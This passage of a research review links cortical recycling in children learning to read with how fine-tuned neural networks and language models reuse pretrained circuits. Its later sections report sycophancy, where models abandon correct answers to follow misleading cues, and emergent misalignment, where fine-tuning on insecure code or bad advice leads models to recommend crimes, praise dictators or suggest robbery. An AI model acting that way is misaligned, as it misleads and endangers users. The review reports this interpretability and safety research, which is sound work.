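Most of the evidence comes from functional MRI, which measures brain activity indirectly through changes in blood oxygen. It divides the brain into small blocks called voxels. A voxel is selective for words if it responds more strongly to words than to other pictures.

In *How Learning to Read Changes the Cortical Networks for Vision and Language* (2010), Dehaene, Pegado and colleagues compared 10 illiterate adults, 22 who had learned to read as adults and 31 who had learned as children. The better people could read, the more strongly the word area responded to writing. Better readers also had slightly weaker responses to faces in the left hemisphere and much stronger ones in the right. This suggested that responses to words had displaced responses to faces in the left hemisphere. But the study compared different people rather than following the same people as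 they learned to read, and averaging across brains can make neighbouring regions seem to overlap.

*The emergence of the visual word form* (Dehaene-Lambertz, Monzalvo and Dehaene, 2018) avoided this problem by scanning the same ten children six or seven times, starting just before their first year of school. Within months, some voxels became selective for words. These voxels had been weakly selective for tools, and they seemed to keep that preference while gaining a stronger one for words. The voxels selective for faces were nearby but separate. The team therefore revised the recycling hypothesis to say that words take over cortex that has not yet specialized much, without changing established responses.

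Nordt, Gomez and colleagues (2020) reached a different conclusion in *Cortical recycling in high-level visual cortex during childhood development*. They scanned 29 children, aged 5 to 12 at the start, over one to five years. The children saw pictures from ten categories, including limbs, which the 2018 study had not tested separately. From ages 5–9 to ages 13–17, the volume of word-selective cortex in the left hemisphere doubled, from about 500 to 1,000 cubic millimetres, while the volume of limb-selective cortex halved. The cortex that became selective for words had been mildly selective for limbs, and had responded less to faces than to other pictures. Both studies are therefore evidence against the idea that words take over cortex selective for faces.

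Selectivity is a comparison, so a region can become less selective for limbs without responding to them any less. Suppose a voxel's response is 1.0 to limbs and 0.5 to everything else. If its response to words rises to 1.5, it is no longer selective for limbs, even though it responds to them just as strongly. Something like this happened in the growing word region, where responses to words rose but responses to limbs did not fall significantly. Responses to limbs did fall in a neighbouring region that had been strongly selective for them.

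*Limb-selective regions in the lateral temporal lobe shrink from childhood to adulthood* (Cohnen, Kahler and colleagues, 2026) adds another reason for caution. The team, which included Nordt, compared 21 children aged 10 to 12 with 20 adults and again found less limb-selective cortex in the adults. But they also found a decline on the outer side of the brain, where the left limb region averaged 718 voxels in children and 357 in adults. They accept that limb regions may shrink for reasons unrelated to recycling, for example because children look more at hands and less at text than adults do.

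It is also unclear whether children lose any ability. According to the National Eye Institute's *NIH-funded study shows children recycle brain regions when acquiring new skills* (2021), Nordt and colleagues planned to examine whether the loss of limb-selective cortex affects behaviour. Older children can still recognize hands, perhaps because other cortex contributes more or because the region can still do this without being selective. The evidence therefore favours partial reuse over complete replacement.

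### Connections that came first

The location of the word area may depend more on its connections than on what it responded to earlier. In 2016, Zeynep Saygin and colleagues reported scanning children at age 5, before they could read, and again at age 8. In the 14 children with usable functional scans, the future word area showed no preference at age 5 for letters over faces or made-up letters. The researchers did not show the children limbs or tools, so they could not have detected the earlier preferences that the other teams found.

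Saygin and colleagues also used scans that traced bundles of nerve fibres in 11 children by measuring how water moves through the brain. They trained a statistical model to predict each voxel's response to words at age 8 from its connections at age 5, and tested it only on children it had not been trained on. The predicted word area was, on average, 1.3 millimetres from the real one. Predictions from a child's own early connections were also better than predictions from the other children's responses to words at age 8.

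Some of these connections may exist from birth. *Innate connectivity patterns drive the development of the visual word form area* (Li, Osher and colleagues, 2020) analysed existing brain scans taken within a week of birth. Activity in the future word area rose and fell with activity in future language regions more closely than activity in neighbouring visual areas did. Reading cannot have caused this link. But neither study altered the connections, so the evidence that they determine the area's location is still correlational.

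Older forms of communication could explain why the connections exist. Ghuman and colleagues suggest that they help people match mouth shapes to speech sounds and objects to names, much as reading links letters to sounds and whole words to meanings. Two stroke patients provide some support. One, with damage on the left, had trouble reading and lip-reading but could recognize faces. The other, with damage on the right, could lip-read but not recognize faces. However, strokes rarely damage only one small region, and researchers have hardly tested whether the word area itself contributes to lip-reading.

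Learning to read may also strengthen the area's connections. *Functional Connectivity Fingerprints of Emerging Reading Skill* (2026) reports that 5- and 6-year-olds who had begun to read had a stronger link between the developing word area and a visual region behind it than those who had not. Unlike studies of older children, it found no link between the word area and a language region in the frontal lobe.

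### Blind readers and the meaning of "word area"

Blind people also use the word area when they read braille. People blind from birth have never recognized objects by sight, so their braille reading cannot reuse visual features learned from objects. The area may instead be useful for its links to language, or for some more general ability to combine parts into wholes. In other experiments, people learned to read invented scripts made of pictures of faces or houses, and these scripts came to activate the area too. Letter shapes therefore seem to matter less than the first version of the recycling hypothesis implied.

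Blindness may also change how the brain develops, so braille reading is an imperfect guide to reading by sight. Ghuman and colleagues describe two ways braille could activate the area. Language regions might send signals back to it, or signals from touch might reach it through connections that visual experience would normally have eliminated.

Researchers also disagree about whether "word area" is a good name. Cathy Price and Joseph Devlin have argued that the area analyses visual shapes in general, and seems specialised for words only because it exchanges signals with language regions. A study of 49 patients provides evidence against this. Electrically stimulating the word area disrupted reading but not picture naming, whereas stimulating regions further forward or closer to the middle of the brain disrupted both.

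But the area may have other roles, even if it is necessary for reading and not for naming pictures. In the conference abstract *Longitudinal development of speech and print processing*, Szukało, Herdzina and Dębska (2026) note that it may also respond to spoken language in adults.

*Small or absent Visual Word Form Area is a trait of dyslexia* (2025) followed 90 children, 65 of whom had dyslexia, for up to a year and found that the area was often small or missing in those with dyslexia. This association alone does not show whether a small area causes poor reading or results from it.

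### Why children confuse b and d

Confusing mirror-image letters, such as b and d, is the best-known example of a limit that reading may have inherited from the visual system. A cup is the same cup whether its handle points left or right, so a visual system that ignores the difference will recognize objects more easily. In 2000, Jennifer Rollenhagen and Carl Olson found that neurons in monkeys' object-recognition cortex responded more similarly to left-right mirror images than to top-bottom mirror images.

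This habit of treating mirror images as the same makes it hard for a child to tell b from d. Young children often confuse such letters, and some write whole words backwards. The recycling hypothesis explains these errors without assuming that anything is wrong with the child. The cortex still has to unlearn its habit of ignoring left-right reversals, which rarely mattered before the child began to read.

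Learning to read seems to weaken the old habit of treating mirror images as the same, and not only for letters. In 2014, Felipe Pegado and colleagues asked adults to judge as quickly as possible whether two images were the same, counting mirror images as the same. People who could not read had no extra difficulty with mirror images. Readers found them harder, especially when the images were strings of letters, but to some extent even when they were ordinary pictures. People who had learned to read as adults also showed the effect. This is a small loss of the kind Dehaene and Cohen predicted.

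The old tendency persists, however. In another experiment, Dehaene and colleagues found that the word area of adult readers treated a picture and its mirror image as alike, but not a word and its mirror image. The area may therefore have learned an exception for writing. If post-training works similarly, an AI assistant's learned goals could also inherit limits from pretraining.

### Teaching an image network to read

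Artificial networks allow researchers to test the recycling idea directly. In 2021, Thomas Hannagan and colleagues trained a convolutional network, a type that looks for the same small patterns all over an image and combines them into larger ones in later layers. CEA's *Minimal computational models accounting for emergence of a specific region* (2021) describes the experiment:

1. The network first learned to identify pictures of objects and scenes.
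2. It then learned to identify 1,000 written words, which varied in position, size, font and case.
3. In some versions, the researchers connected only a subset of the units in a late layer to the word outputs, to imitate the word area's special links to language.

A limited set of units became selective for written words. Disabling these units impaired the network's reading in particular. The network matched the human word area best when only some units connected to the word outputs, which suggests that recycling and early connections can work together.

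Agrawal and Dehaene (2024), in *Cracking the neural code for word recognition in convolutional neural networks*, repeated the approach with several scripts. They took a network that could sort pictures into 1,000 categories and continued its training with the same pictures plus 1,000 words. Other copies of the network got the same amount of further training on pictures alone. In the second-to-last layer, these copies had about four word-selective units on average, while the networks trained on words had between 40 and 100. The extra units must therefore have come from learning words, not just from longer training.

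The networks that learned French identified 88.2% of test words correctly. In one of them, the share of word-selective units increased from 0.02% in the first layer to 13.6% in the second-to-last, although early units could still contribute to reading without preferring words. Most of the word-selective units in the second-to-last layer responded to certain letters at a particular place in the word, such as second from the start, wherever the word appeared in the image, so the network could distinguish "form" from "from". It could build this response from earlier units that detected how far a letter was from the blank space at either end of a word.

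Learning to read barely affected the networks' accuracy on pictures, which was 36.8% before they learned words and 36.4% afterwards. But the training data still included pictures, which is a standard protection against catastrophic forgetting, so the result does not show what would have happened if the networks had trained on words alone. Children have the same protection, since they keep seeing objects while they learn to read.

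A count of word-selective units also doesn't show that the network co-opted them. A unit that once responded to road signs would be a good candidate for co-option, while one that had hardly responded to anything would be more like the spare units in the addition networks. Running the original network would show which kind each unit was.

In *Convolutional networks can model the functional modulation of MEG responses during reading*, van Vliet and colleagues took a network trained on images, trained it further to recognize words, and compared it with recordings from the brain. The network accurately predicted how the strength of three brain responses would change as volunteers looked at different kinds of text. This does not show that the network and the brain reused similar parts.

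### How close reading is to fine-tuning

In the genetic cases, mutations changed DNA and selection acted on the resulting variation over generations. Learning to read changes the strengths of connections within a single child's brain, many of them already adjusted by earlier learning. Fine-tuning likewise changes network weights that earlier training had already adjusted. A teacher or engineer chooses the new task but not which parts will perform it.

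This case is also useful because every new reader repeats the process, so neuroscientists can scan children before and after their first reading lessons. But they cannot copy a child's brain and train the copies differently, as Agrawal and Dehaene did with their network. A child's brain also matures during the same years, which makes it harder to tell which changes come from reading.

Writing differs from fine-tuning data because people have had thousands of years to adapt it to the brain. In 2006, Mark Changizi and colleagues found that the arrangements of lines most common in the world's scripts are also common in natural scenes. Scripts may have kept the shapes that human vision already handled well. If so, part of the fit between letters and the word area comes from changes in the letters, and an arbitrary new task might fit a pretrained network much less well.

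## Reused circuits in fine-tuned language models

Reuse is easier to test in language models than in brains because researchers can find a circuit in a base model and then look for the same circuit in fine-tuned versions of it. Early studies agreed that old abilities usually survive fine-tuning but differed on how fine-tuning affects them.

### Strengthened, covered over or bypassed

Prakash, Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, studied how models keep track of objects. Each prompt lists seven boxes and their contents, for example an apple in Box F, and the model has to say what one of the boxes contains. In the base model Llama-7B, the team found a circuit of 72 attention heads that works roughly like this:

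1. Some heads gather information about the part of the list that mentions the right box.
2. A second group works out the position of the right object in the list.
3. A third group passes this position to the end of the prompt.
4. The last group looks up the object at that position and copies it.

The team then tested the same 72 heads in three fine-tuned versions of the model, replacing the output of every other head with its average:

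| Model | Fine-tuned on | Accuracy of whole model | Accuracy with only the 72 heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | Nothing | 66% | 66% |
| Vicuna-7B | Conversations | 67% | 65% |
| Goat-7B | Arithmetic, with a low-rank adapter | 82% | 73% |
| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic, all weights | 82% | 72% |

Random sets of 72 heads scored almost zero. When the team searched for the circuit from scratch in the two arithmetic models, they found 175 heads, including most of the original ones, and the additional heads did the same jobs. They also inserted the outputs of the last group of heads from the arithmetic models into the base model, and its accuracy rose to the fine-tuned level. This would probably have failed if fine-tuning had changed how those heads encode information.

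This is good evidence that the circuit survived fine-tuning, but its survival isn't co-option, because the circuit had the same role before and after. The arithmetic data contained no boxes, so the improvement was a side effect. Prakash and colleagues did not test whether the models also use the circuit for arithmetic.

*Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (Jain, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) describes a clearer case of co-option. In one experiment, the researchers trained small networks to count letters in a string, almost always the letter a. They then fine-tuned the networks to count b's, using strings with exactly one more b than a, so a network could count the a's as before and add one. After fine-tuning at a low learning rate, removing just 5 to 15 neurons restored the old skill and damaged the new one. Jain and colleagues call such a thin,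 removable layer a wrapper. The wrapper formed partly because the experiment's data offered this shortcut. When they removed the shortcut and raised the learning rate in a related network, fine-tuning changed more of the computation.

Researchers also fine-tuned small story-writing models to avoid plot twists. One method reduced the share of stories with a twist to 12%, the same as for a model that had never trained on twists. But after 30 steps of training to write twists, the share rose to 56% in the fine-tuned model and only 31% in the model that had never trained on them. The fine-tuned model had apparently kept some of its old ability.

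Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, looked at training meant to make GPT-2 Medium less toxic. They used direct preference optimization (DPO), which shows a model pairs of answers and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the other. Besides attention heads, the model has layers of simple units. Each unit compares the current activations x with a key vector k and adds a multiple of a value vector v:

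x ← x + f(k·x)v

Some of these value vectors made insults and obscenities more likely. DPO reduced the model's average toxicity score on provocative prompts from 0.453 to 0.208, but hardly changed these vectors. Tiny changes across many earlier units moved x away from the toxic units' keys, which made those units less active. Multiplying the keys of seven toxic units by ten then raised the score to 0.458.

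The toxic units clearly still worked. It is less certain that bypassing them was the main reason the model became less toxic, because strengthening units that promote obscenities might make any model more toxic.

The changes from DPO were spread across many layers, whereas the wrappers were concentrated in a few neurons. Lee and colleagues suggest that this is because DPO, unlike ordinary fine-tuning, penalizes departures from the base model's outputs, but they did not test this.

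### Eight heads behind several biases

A model that answers a multiple-choice question correctly may switch to a wrong answer if the user adds "I think the answer is B." People often blame post-training for such sycophancy, partly because human raters can prefer answers that agree with them. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, tested whether post-training really builds the attention heads responsible. They used four kinds of misleading cue:

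- The user suggests a wrong answer.
- The conversation includes a fake earlier answer, supposedly from the model.
- The prompt mentions an irrelevant fact about a wrong option.
- An example earlier in the prompt shows the same question with a wrong answer.

They started with questions that a model answered correctly without the cue and wrongly with it. To find the important heads, they patched in each head's output from the prompt without the cue and checked whether this restored the correct answer.

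They then replaced the outputs of the eight most effective heads together, mostly on answer changes they had not used to choose the heads. This reversed 92% of the changes in Llama-3.1-8B, 85% in Qwen-2.5-7B and 69% in Gemma-2-9B, compared with at most 8% for random sets of eight heads. The Llama figure may be slightly too high, because they had also used about a fifth of its test cases to choose the heads.

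The four biases also share many of these heads. When Gupta and colleagues chose heads using three kinds of cue and tested them on the fourth, the heads reversed 81–98% of the changes in Llama and 60–75% in Gemma. The effect was spread across more heads in a larger model, Qwen-2.5-14B, where eight heads reversed only 44% of the changes and 16 reversed 58%.

### The heads existed before post-training

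Comparisons between base models and assistants can mislead because of the format of the prompt. Assistants normally read prompts in a chat format, with markers that show whose turn it is. Many base models rarely answer correctly in this format even without a cue, so they have few correct answers to abandon. Both kinds of model can read plain text. The table shows how often each model switched to the cued wrong answer, on questions that both versions answered correctly without the cue:

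| Model family | Base, chat format | Assistant, chat format | Base, plain text | Assistant, plain text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2b | 0% | 62% | 70% | 62% |
| Gemma-2-9b | 2% | 37% | 71% | 25% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0% | 48% | 75% | 58% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 46% | 14% | 51% | 19% |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 20% | 15% | 25% | 8% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 19% | 77% | 33% | 43% |

In chat format, post-training seems to have made four of the six families more susceptible. In plain text, only OLMo-2 shows an increase, and that increase was not statistically significant when the researchers scored the generated text instead of the probabilities of the answer letters.

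So the behaviour existed before post-training, but the same heads might not have caused it in the base models. Gupta and colleagues investigated this with Tulu-3, a family of assistants with public checkpoints from each stage of post-training. Its 8-billion-weight version started from the Llama-3.1-8B base model. In the checkpoint after supervised fine-tuning, they replaced the query and output weights of six heads with the base model's. These weights help determine which tokens a head attends to and what it outputs. The assistant still chose the cued wrong answer on 81–82% of prompts, compared with 80% before. Putting the assistant's first 12 layers into the base model raised the base model's rate from 21% to 90%, so copying weights can change this behaviour.

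However, a transplanted head still receives its inputs from the assistant's other layers, so the result shows only that changes to the transplanted weights do not explain the difference between the assistant and the base model.

Another experiment gives more direct evidence. The researchers put eight ordinary dialogue turns before each question, which made the base model follow cues more often in chat format. Replacing the outputs of six heads then reversed 53% of the answer changes, while replacing those of random sets of heads reversed 2% on average. The base model's weights had not changed, so these heads could already transmit a cue's influence before fine-tuning.

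### Switched on by 200 ordinary examples

A little fine-tuning made the Llama base model much more likely to follow misleading cues in chat format. Gupta and colleagues trained low-rank adapters for the model on about 200 general assistant examples, none with a misleading cue. The model chose the cued wrong answer on about 22% of test prompts before training and 86–94% afterwards. The Tulu-3 checkpoint, which was trained on 939,000 examples, did so on 80%. The eight heads found in Meta's own Llama assistant accounted for much of the effect, since replacing their outputs reversed 54–73% of the answer changes. Training on 200 examples of code had a similar effect, though the eight heads accounted for less of it.

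These percentages are high partly because the researchers picked questions on which Meta's assistant followed the cue. The briefly trained models were also less accurate without a cue. But on questions chosen without regard to any model's answers, a cue raised the probability of the wrong answer by 47 percentage points in both the briefly trained model and the Tulu-3 checkpoint.

This resembles a regulator switching on an existing gene network. The training examples rewarded ordinary assistant answers, and cue-following in chat format appeared as a by-product. The chat format seems to matter. In one comparison, the base model changed 46% of its correct answers when given the eight dialogue turns, but none when given the same text without chat roles. The comparison was not planned in advance and used only 41 prompts based on 11 questions.

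### Reinforcement learning strengthens the effect

Gupta and colleagues also compared checkpoints of Tulu-3 and OLMo-2, another open model family, from before and after the final stage of reinforcement learning. They measured how much a cue raised the probability of the wrong answer. The effect grew in 12 of 13 tests, by 1 to 12 percentage points, and 11 of the increases remained significant after correction for the number of tests. The exception was the 70-billion-weight version of Tulu-3, whose weights had barely changed at this stage.

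The rewards at this stage came from automatic checks, so human raters' preference for agreement probably does not explain the increase directly.

To find out what had changed inside the models, the researchers ran each checkpoint with the other's attention patterns in six middle layers. When the cue was a suggested answer, this moved each checkpoint 61–73% of the way to the other's susceptibility. Swapping the patterns in twenty random sets of six layers in each family moved it less than 30%, but these sets deliberately excluded other layers known to matter. In Tulu-3, swapping the patterns in one of those excluded layers moved the effect by 64–68%. The important changes were therefore not confined to the six middle layers.

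Fine-tuned models that reuse attention heads from pretraining can still differ in how strongly they follow cues. Meta's assistant and Tulu-3 started from the same base model, but cues affected Meta's assistant about 15 percentage points less.

The evidence for a shared circuit is also much weaker outside multiple-choice questions. When models answered open questions after a user had stated a wrong belief, replacing the circuit's outputs reversed 15.6% of the answer changes in Gemma-2-2b and 7.1% in Llama. The best random sets reversed 7.1% and 5.4%. Perhaps the heads partly select an answer letter, which would explain why they matter less when there are no letters. Replacing the circuit's outputs had a larger effect when a user challenged a correct answer in a second turn, reversing 75% of the model's retractions in Gemma and 44% in Llama.

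Following cues can also be useful. Cutting Gemma-2-2b's attention to the cue by 90% removed 75% of the errors that wrong cues had added, but also 76% of the accuracy that correct cues had added. This changed every attention head, so it does not show what the circuit alone contributes. But it suggests that sycophancy may be hard to remove without losing the ability to take good advice.

### Old components with new connections

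Reuse may look different when the base model is bad at the task. In *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) chose five kinds of mathematics problem on which a base model answered 16–40% of questions correctly. Fine-tuning all its weights raised its accuracy to 79–100%.

At several checkpoints, Wang and colleagues estimated how much each connection between components mattered and kept the top 5% as the circuit. During fine-tuning, connections entered or left the circuit at two to three times the rate of components. Most of these changes were in the middle layers, while the early layers stayed much the same. They conclude that fine-tuning mainly changes the connections between existing components.

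They then gave larger low-rank adapters to the five layers whose connections had changed most. On addition and subtraction with numbers up to 300, the model answered 82.7% of problems correctly, compared with 77.5% when five random layers got the larger adapters. This is some evidence that the changed connections mattered.

The contrast between components and connections may be partly an artefact of the method. A component stays in the circuit as long as any of its connections does, so components will tend to look more stable than connections even if fine-tuning does not specifically preserve them. Even if Wang and colleagues are right, rewiring is still a form of reuse, as it was for the bacterial regulator NtrC. Their results therefore count against the idea that fine-tuning only adds a thin wrapper, but not against co-option.

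The effect also seems to depend on the kind of training, as in Rojas Nunez and colleagues' comparison of reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning. According to Gupta and colleagues, Honglin Zhang and colleagues reported in 2026 that reinforcement learning made activity inside circuits stronger and spread it more evenly across connections, while DPO had weaker or inconsistent effects.

### When to expect reuse

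Reuse should help more when the old and new tasks are related. Mohamud and Brink (2025) tested this in *An empirical study of task and feature correlations*, using images of two digits side by side. They first trained a network to name the left digit, then kept its hidden layers and trained a new output layer to name the right digit. They controlled how closely the two tasks were correlated by choosing which digits appeared together.

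Accuracy on the right digit rose with the correlation. When the correlation was perfect, the original network had already learned to use the right side of the image, because that side helped to predict the left digit. When the tasks were unrelated, keeping only the lower layers and retraining the rest worked better than keeping every layer.

But even with no correlation, a simple network could name the right digit about half the time when both digits were handwritten, compared with 10% for guessing. Mohamud and Brink think this is because some of the network's random starting weights survived the first round of training and still carried information about the right digit. A pretrained network can therefore help with a new task even if it learned nothing relevant to that task.

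Pretraining text covers so many subjects that most assistant tasks are probably related to something in it. Reuse would therefore be common in language models, though less so for tasks such as reading an arbitrary cipher.

The network's starting weights also affect reuse, according to Anguita, Locatello and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning*. They analysed diagonal linear networks, which are simple enough to solve mathematically. The output is a weighted sum of the inputs:

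y = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …

Each coefficient β comes from multiplying a first-layer weight by a second-layer weight. (Strictly, it is the difference between two such products, so that it can be negative.) When there are fewer training examples than inputs, many sets of coefficients fit the data perfectly. Anguita and colleagues proved that fine-tuning chooses the set with the lowest total penalty, where the penalty for using each input depends on a number k:

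√k = 2c(1 + λ)(1 + √(1 + (β_old/c)²)) + γ²

Here β_old is the input's coefficient after pretraining, and c is the overall size of the starting weights. λ runs from −1 to 1 and is negative if the first layer starts with smaller weights than the second. The researchers reset the second layer to size γ before fine-tuning. A larger k lowers the penalty for using an input.

For example, suppose c = 0.01 and both λ and γ are 0. Then √k is about 2.02 for an input that pretraining gave a coefficient of 1, but only 0.04 for an input that pretraining did not use. The penalty for giving the input a coefficient of 1 in fine-tuning is 0.23 in the first case and 1.81 in the second, so the network will favour inputs it has used before. But if γ is 10, the γ² term dominates, both penalties are about 0.005, and pretraining has almost no influence on which inputs the network uses.

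The theory distinguishes four regimes:

| | Pretraining influences the solution | Pretraining has little influence |
|---|---|---|
| Features stay nearly fixed in fine-tuning | Reuses old features without refining them | Neither reuses old features nor learns new ones |
| Features change in fine-tuning | Reuses old features and refines them | Learns features afresh |

Smaller starting weights in the first layer help a network both reuse and refine its features. They help most when the new task needs only some of the old features, because the network can concentrate on those.

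In these networks, λ affects fine-tuning but not which solution pretraining finds. Two networks could therefore behave identically after pretraining and still differ in how much they reuse. Anguita and colleagues also found that starting weights affected fine-tuning in image networks and in transformers, the type of network behind language models, trained on clock-style arithmetic. But the theory assumes that the network's output is reset to zero before fine-tuning, whereas a language model normally keeps its pretrained outputs. It is therefore uncertain which of the four regimes, if any, describes the fine-tuning of a large language model.

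## Emergent misalignment and pretrained personas

Gupta and colleagues found that about 200 ordinary training examples could trigger a behavior that none of the examples contained. Harmful examples can have a much broader side effect, which researchers call emergent misalignment. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks with insecure answers, although the requests had not asked for insecure code. The model then gave harmful answers to some questions unrelated to programming. For example, it recommended crimes and praised dictators.

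*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that 20% of the model's answers were misaligned on eight questions selected by Betley's team, but only 6% on a wider set of 48. In most studies of this kind, a second language model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer usually counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above about 50 for coherence. The coherence threshold excludes gibberish.

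Betley and colleagues also trained a model on nearly the same insecure code, but with requests that presented the code as material for a security course. Most of the broad misalignment disappeared, so the code's flaws alone cannot explain it.

### Two explanations

One explanation is that the model infers what sort of author writes such text. Suppose it starts with a 1% probability that the assistant is malicious. A malicious author would write insecure code 90% of the time, and a careful one 5% of the time. Each insecure answer then multiplies the odds of malice by 18, so the probability rises to 15% after one example, 77% after two and 98% after three. But if the user asks for insecure code to teach with, a careful author would also supply it 90% of the time, so the probability stays at 1%.

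If pretraining has built features that represent malicious authors, gradient descent can reduce the loss on insecure code by strengthening those features, since they make such code more likely. The same features would then affect answers on other subjects.

The other explanation is that misalignment spreads as a side effect of training. Gradient updates change whichever weights help the model write insecure code, and some of those weights also influence unrelated answers. Gouki Minegishi and colleagues have proposed a version based on superposition, in which harmful training data has the most effect when its features lie close to toxic ones.

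In both explanations the broader harm is a by-product, but only the first requires an existing representation of the author. The first also predicts that bad answers on several subjects should do more damage than the same number on one subject, because they are better evidence about the author's general character.

It is also unclear why training doesn't produce a model that writes bad code but is otherwise unchanged. Anna Soligo and colleagues argue that general misalignment is a more stable solution than narrow misalignment and gives a lower loss (summarized in Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, *Follow the Gradient*, 2026).

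### The toxic persona feature

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues found features in GPT-4o that fit the first explanation. They fine-tuned copies of the model on insecure code or on bad advice in one of eight subjects, and every dataset caused emergent misalignment. In an example from OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), a model trained on bad car-maintenance advice suggested that a user who needed money quickly rob a bank.

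The team then searched for the features responsible:

1. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the model's activations for pretraining text, which gave a dictionary of 2.1 million features.
2. They measured how much each feature's activity rose after harmful fine-tuning, using 44 test questions, and chose 1,000 candidates.
3. They steered the original GPT-4o with each candidate and kept the ten that most strongly produced misaligned answers.

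The strongest of the ten features responds most to quotations from morally questionable characters, such as a scheming villain in fan fiction. Wang and colleagues called it the "toxic persona" feature. Adding it to the original model produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models made them give fewer. Several of the others relate to sarcasm.

Wang and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o learned to represent many characters in pretraining, some of them harmful. Strengthening a harmful character makes bad advice more likely and also brings out the character's other behaviour. Reinforcement learning also caused emergent misalignment, even though a reward gives a model much less information than an example answer does. This suggests that the model already had much of what it needed to become misaligned.

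The steering experiment shows that the feature's direction could already produce harmful answers before the harmful fine-tuning. But the team chose the feature because its activity had risen after that fine-tuning, and they tested it in a model that had already been post-trained.

### Tracing the features to web documents

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated this search in four open models and then looked for pretraining text that could have produced the features. They steered the models with 126 features that looked relevant, and 25 of these features caused emergent misalignment. The strongest, in Gemma 3 27B, made 62% of answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% after harmful fine-tuning. Random features from the same lists had almost no effect.

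The models' pretraining data is not public, so the team ranked a million web documents from another collection by how strongly each one activated the features. The top documents included descriptions of fictional villains, stories of domination and first-person accounts of abuse. For some features, the documents shared a mocking tone rather than a subject.

Vetter and colleagues next tested whether such documents could themselves cause emergent misalignment. They paired human-written documents with suitable user requests and fine-tuned three models on them. The highest rate of misaligned answers was 4.6%, and in that case 32% of answers were incoherent. They also had another language model use the documents to write new requests and answers. After training on these, up to 10.4% of answers were misaligned, with less than 10% incoherent. The model that reached 10.4% gave 4.0% misaligned answers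 when trained on new requests and answers based on random documents.

The subject matter therefore contributed to the effect, but so did the question-and-answer format or something about machine-written text. The team suggests that fine-tuning may attach an existing persona to the assistant's role instead of creating a new one. That would be co-option, but a document that activates a feature did not necessarily help create it, and these documents may not have been in the models' pretraining data.

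### A subspace found before the harmful training

Nadaf chose the directions to test before any harmful fine-tuning. The model was Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open assistant, and the method had four steps:

1. The model writes an answer after a neutral instruction.
2. It then reads the same answer twice, once after an instruction that describes the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one that describes the speaker as careful.
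3. Nadaf subtracts one set of activations from the other. Because the answer is identical, the difference reflects what the instructions implied about the speaker.
4. After repeating this with other descriptions, Nadaf keeps the four directions that capture most of the differences. Together they define a subspace, a small part of the model's 5,120-dimensional space of activations.

Nadaf found a separate subspace for each of four subjects, including code. On a scale where 1 means complete overlap, the average overlap between subjects was 0.51, compared with 0.0008 for random subspaces. The part they shared was mostly distinct from writing style, since about 82% of it lay outside a similar subspace for style.

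To remove the subspace, Nadaf changed the activations h at several layers throughout fine-tuning:

h ← h − UUᵀh

The columns of U are the directions of the subspace, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others. In a separate experiment, Nadaf steered the original model with the persona directions.

| Experiment | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on bad advice | 27.7% |
| The same, with the persona subspace removed | 0.0% |
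| The same, with a random subspace removed | 27.5% |
| No fine-tuning, persona directions added at five increasing strengths | 0.0%, 0.3%, 5.6%, 19.8%, 45.4% |
| No fine-tuning, random direction added | 0% |

The subspace overlaps with a direction that earlier researchers had linked to the assistant's normal character, so removing the subspace might have worked by disrupting the assistant in general. But when Nadaf removed only the part at right angles to that direction, the rate was still 0.0%. A remaining weakness is that the random subspace, despite having the same number of dimensions, may have carried much less of the model's activity.

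### Why later edits failed

Removing the subspace from the activations of a model that had already gone through harmful fine-tuning eliminated only 36% of the misalignment. Nadaf also tried three ways of editing the weights after fine-tuning:

- The first tried to remove the harmful tendency but keep the model's ability to portray a bad character. That ability declined at least as much as the tendency did.
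- The second subtracted the persona component from the changes that fine-tuning had made to the weights. This component was only 0.3% of the total change, and subtracting it did not reduce the broader misalignment.
- The third tried to stop certain weights from writing to the subspace. Adding the persona directions still brought back the harmful behaviour at the same strength as before. When Nadaf extracted the directions again, about 97% of what they captured lay inside the subspace that the edit had supposedly cleared.

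Preventing the weights from changing along the subspace during fine-tuning made no difference either. The rate was 26.6%, compared with 26.7% without the restriction. So the harmful behaviour seems to depend on the subspace in the activations, while the weight changes that cause the behaviour lie outside that subspace. Lee and colleagues found a similar separation for toxicity in GPT-2 Medium.

All three edits translated the subspace into weights by the same method, and the result had almost no overlap with the directions that matter for misalignment. Their failure therefore does not rule out other ways of editing weights.

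### What Nadaf's experiments leave open

The most serious problem is that removing the subspace also eliminated the trained skill. The model's score for learning to give bad advice fell from 0.90 to 0.00. Neither explanation predicts broader harm in a model that never learned the narrow lesson, so the result does not show that the subspace makes a narrow lesson spread. Nadaf also notes that the removal may have left the model unable to represent any bad character. The injection experiment avoids this problem, but it shows only that the subspace can produce misalignment, not that fine-tuning normally works through it.

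Betley and colleagues' most informative comparison, between insecure code and its educational version, also failed to replicate. In Nadaf's own fine-tuned models, the judge rated 1.8–5.2% of answers misaligned after training on insecure code and 4.5–8.0% after training on the educational version, the reverse of the original pattern.

A more sensitive measurement did show a difference. Nadaf calculated how far the first step of training would shift the model's preference from harmless answers towards harmful ones. Insecure code caused a larger shift than the same code paired with an educational request on 69% of 75 groups of test questions. But the average difference was only about 7% of the shift common to both versions, and harmless conversation pushed the model towards harmful answers more strongly than insecure code did.

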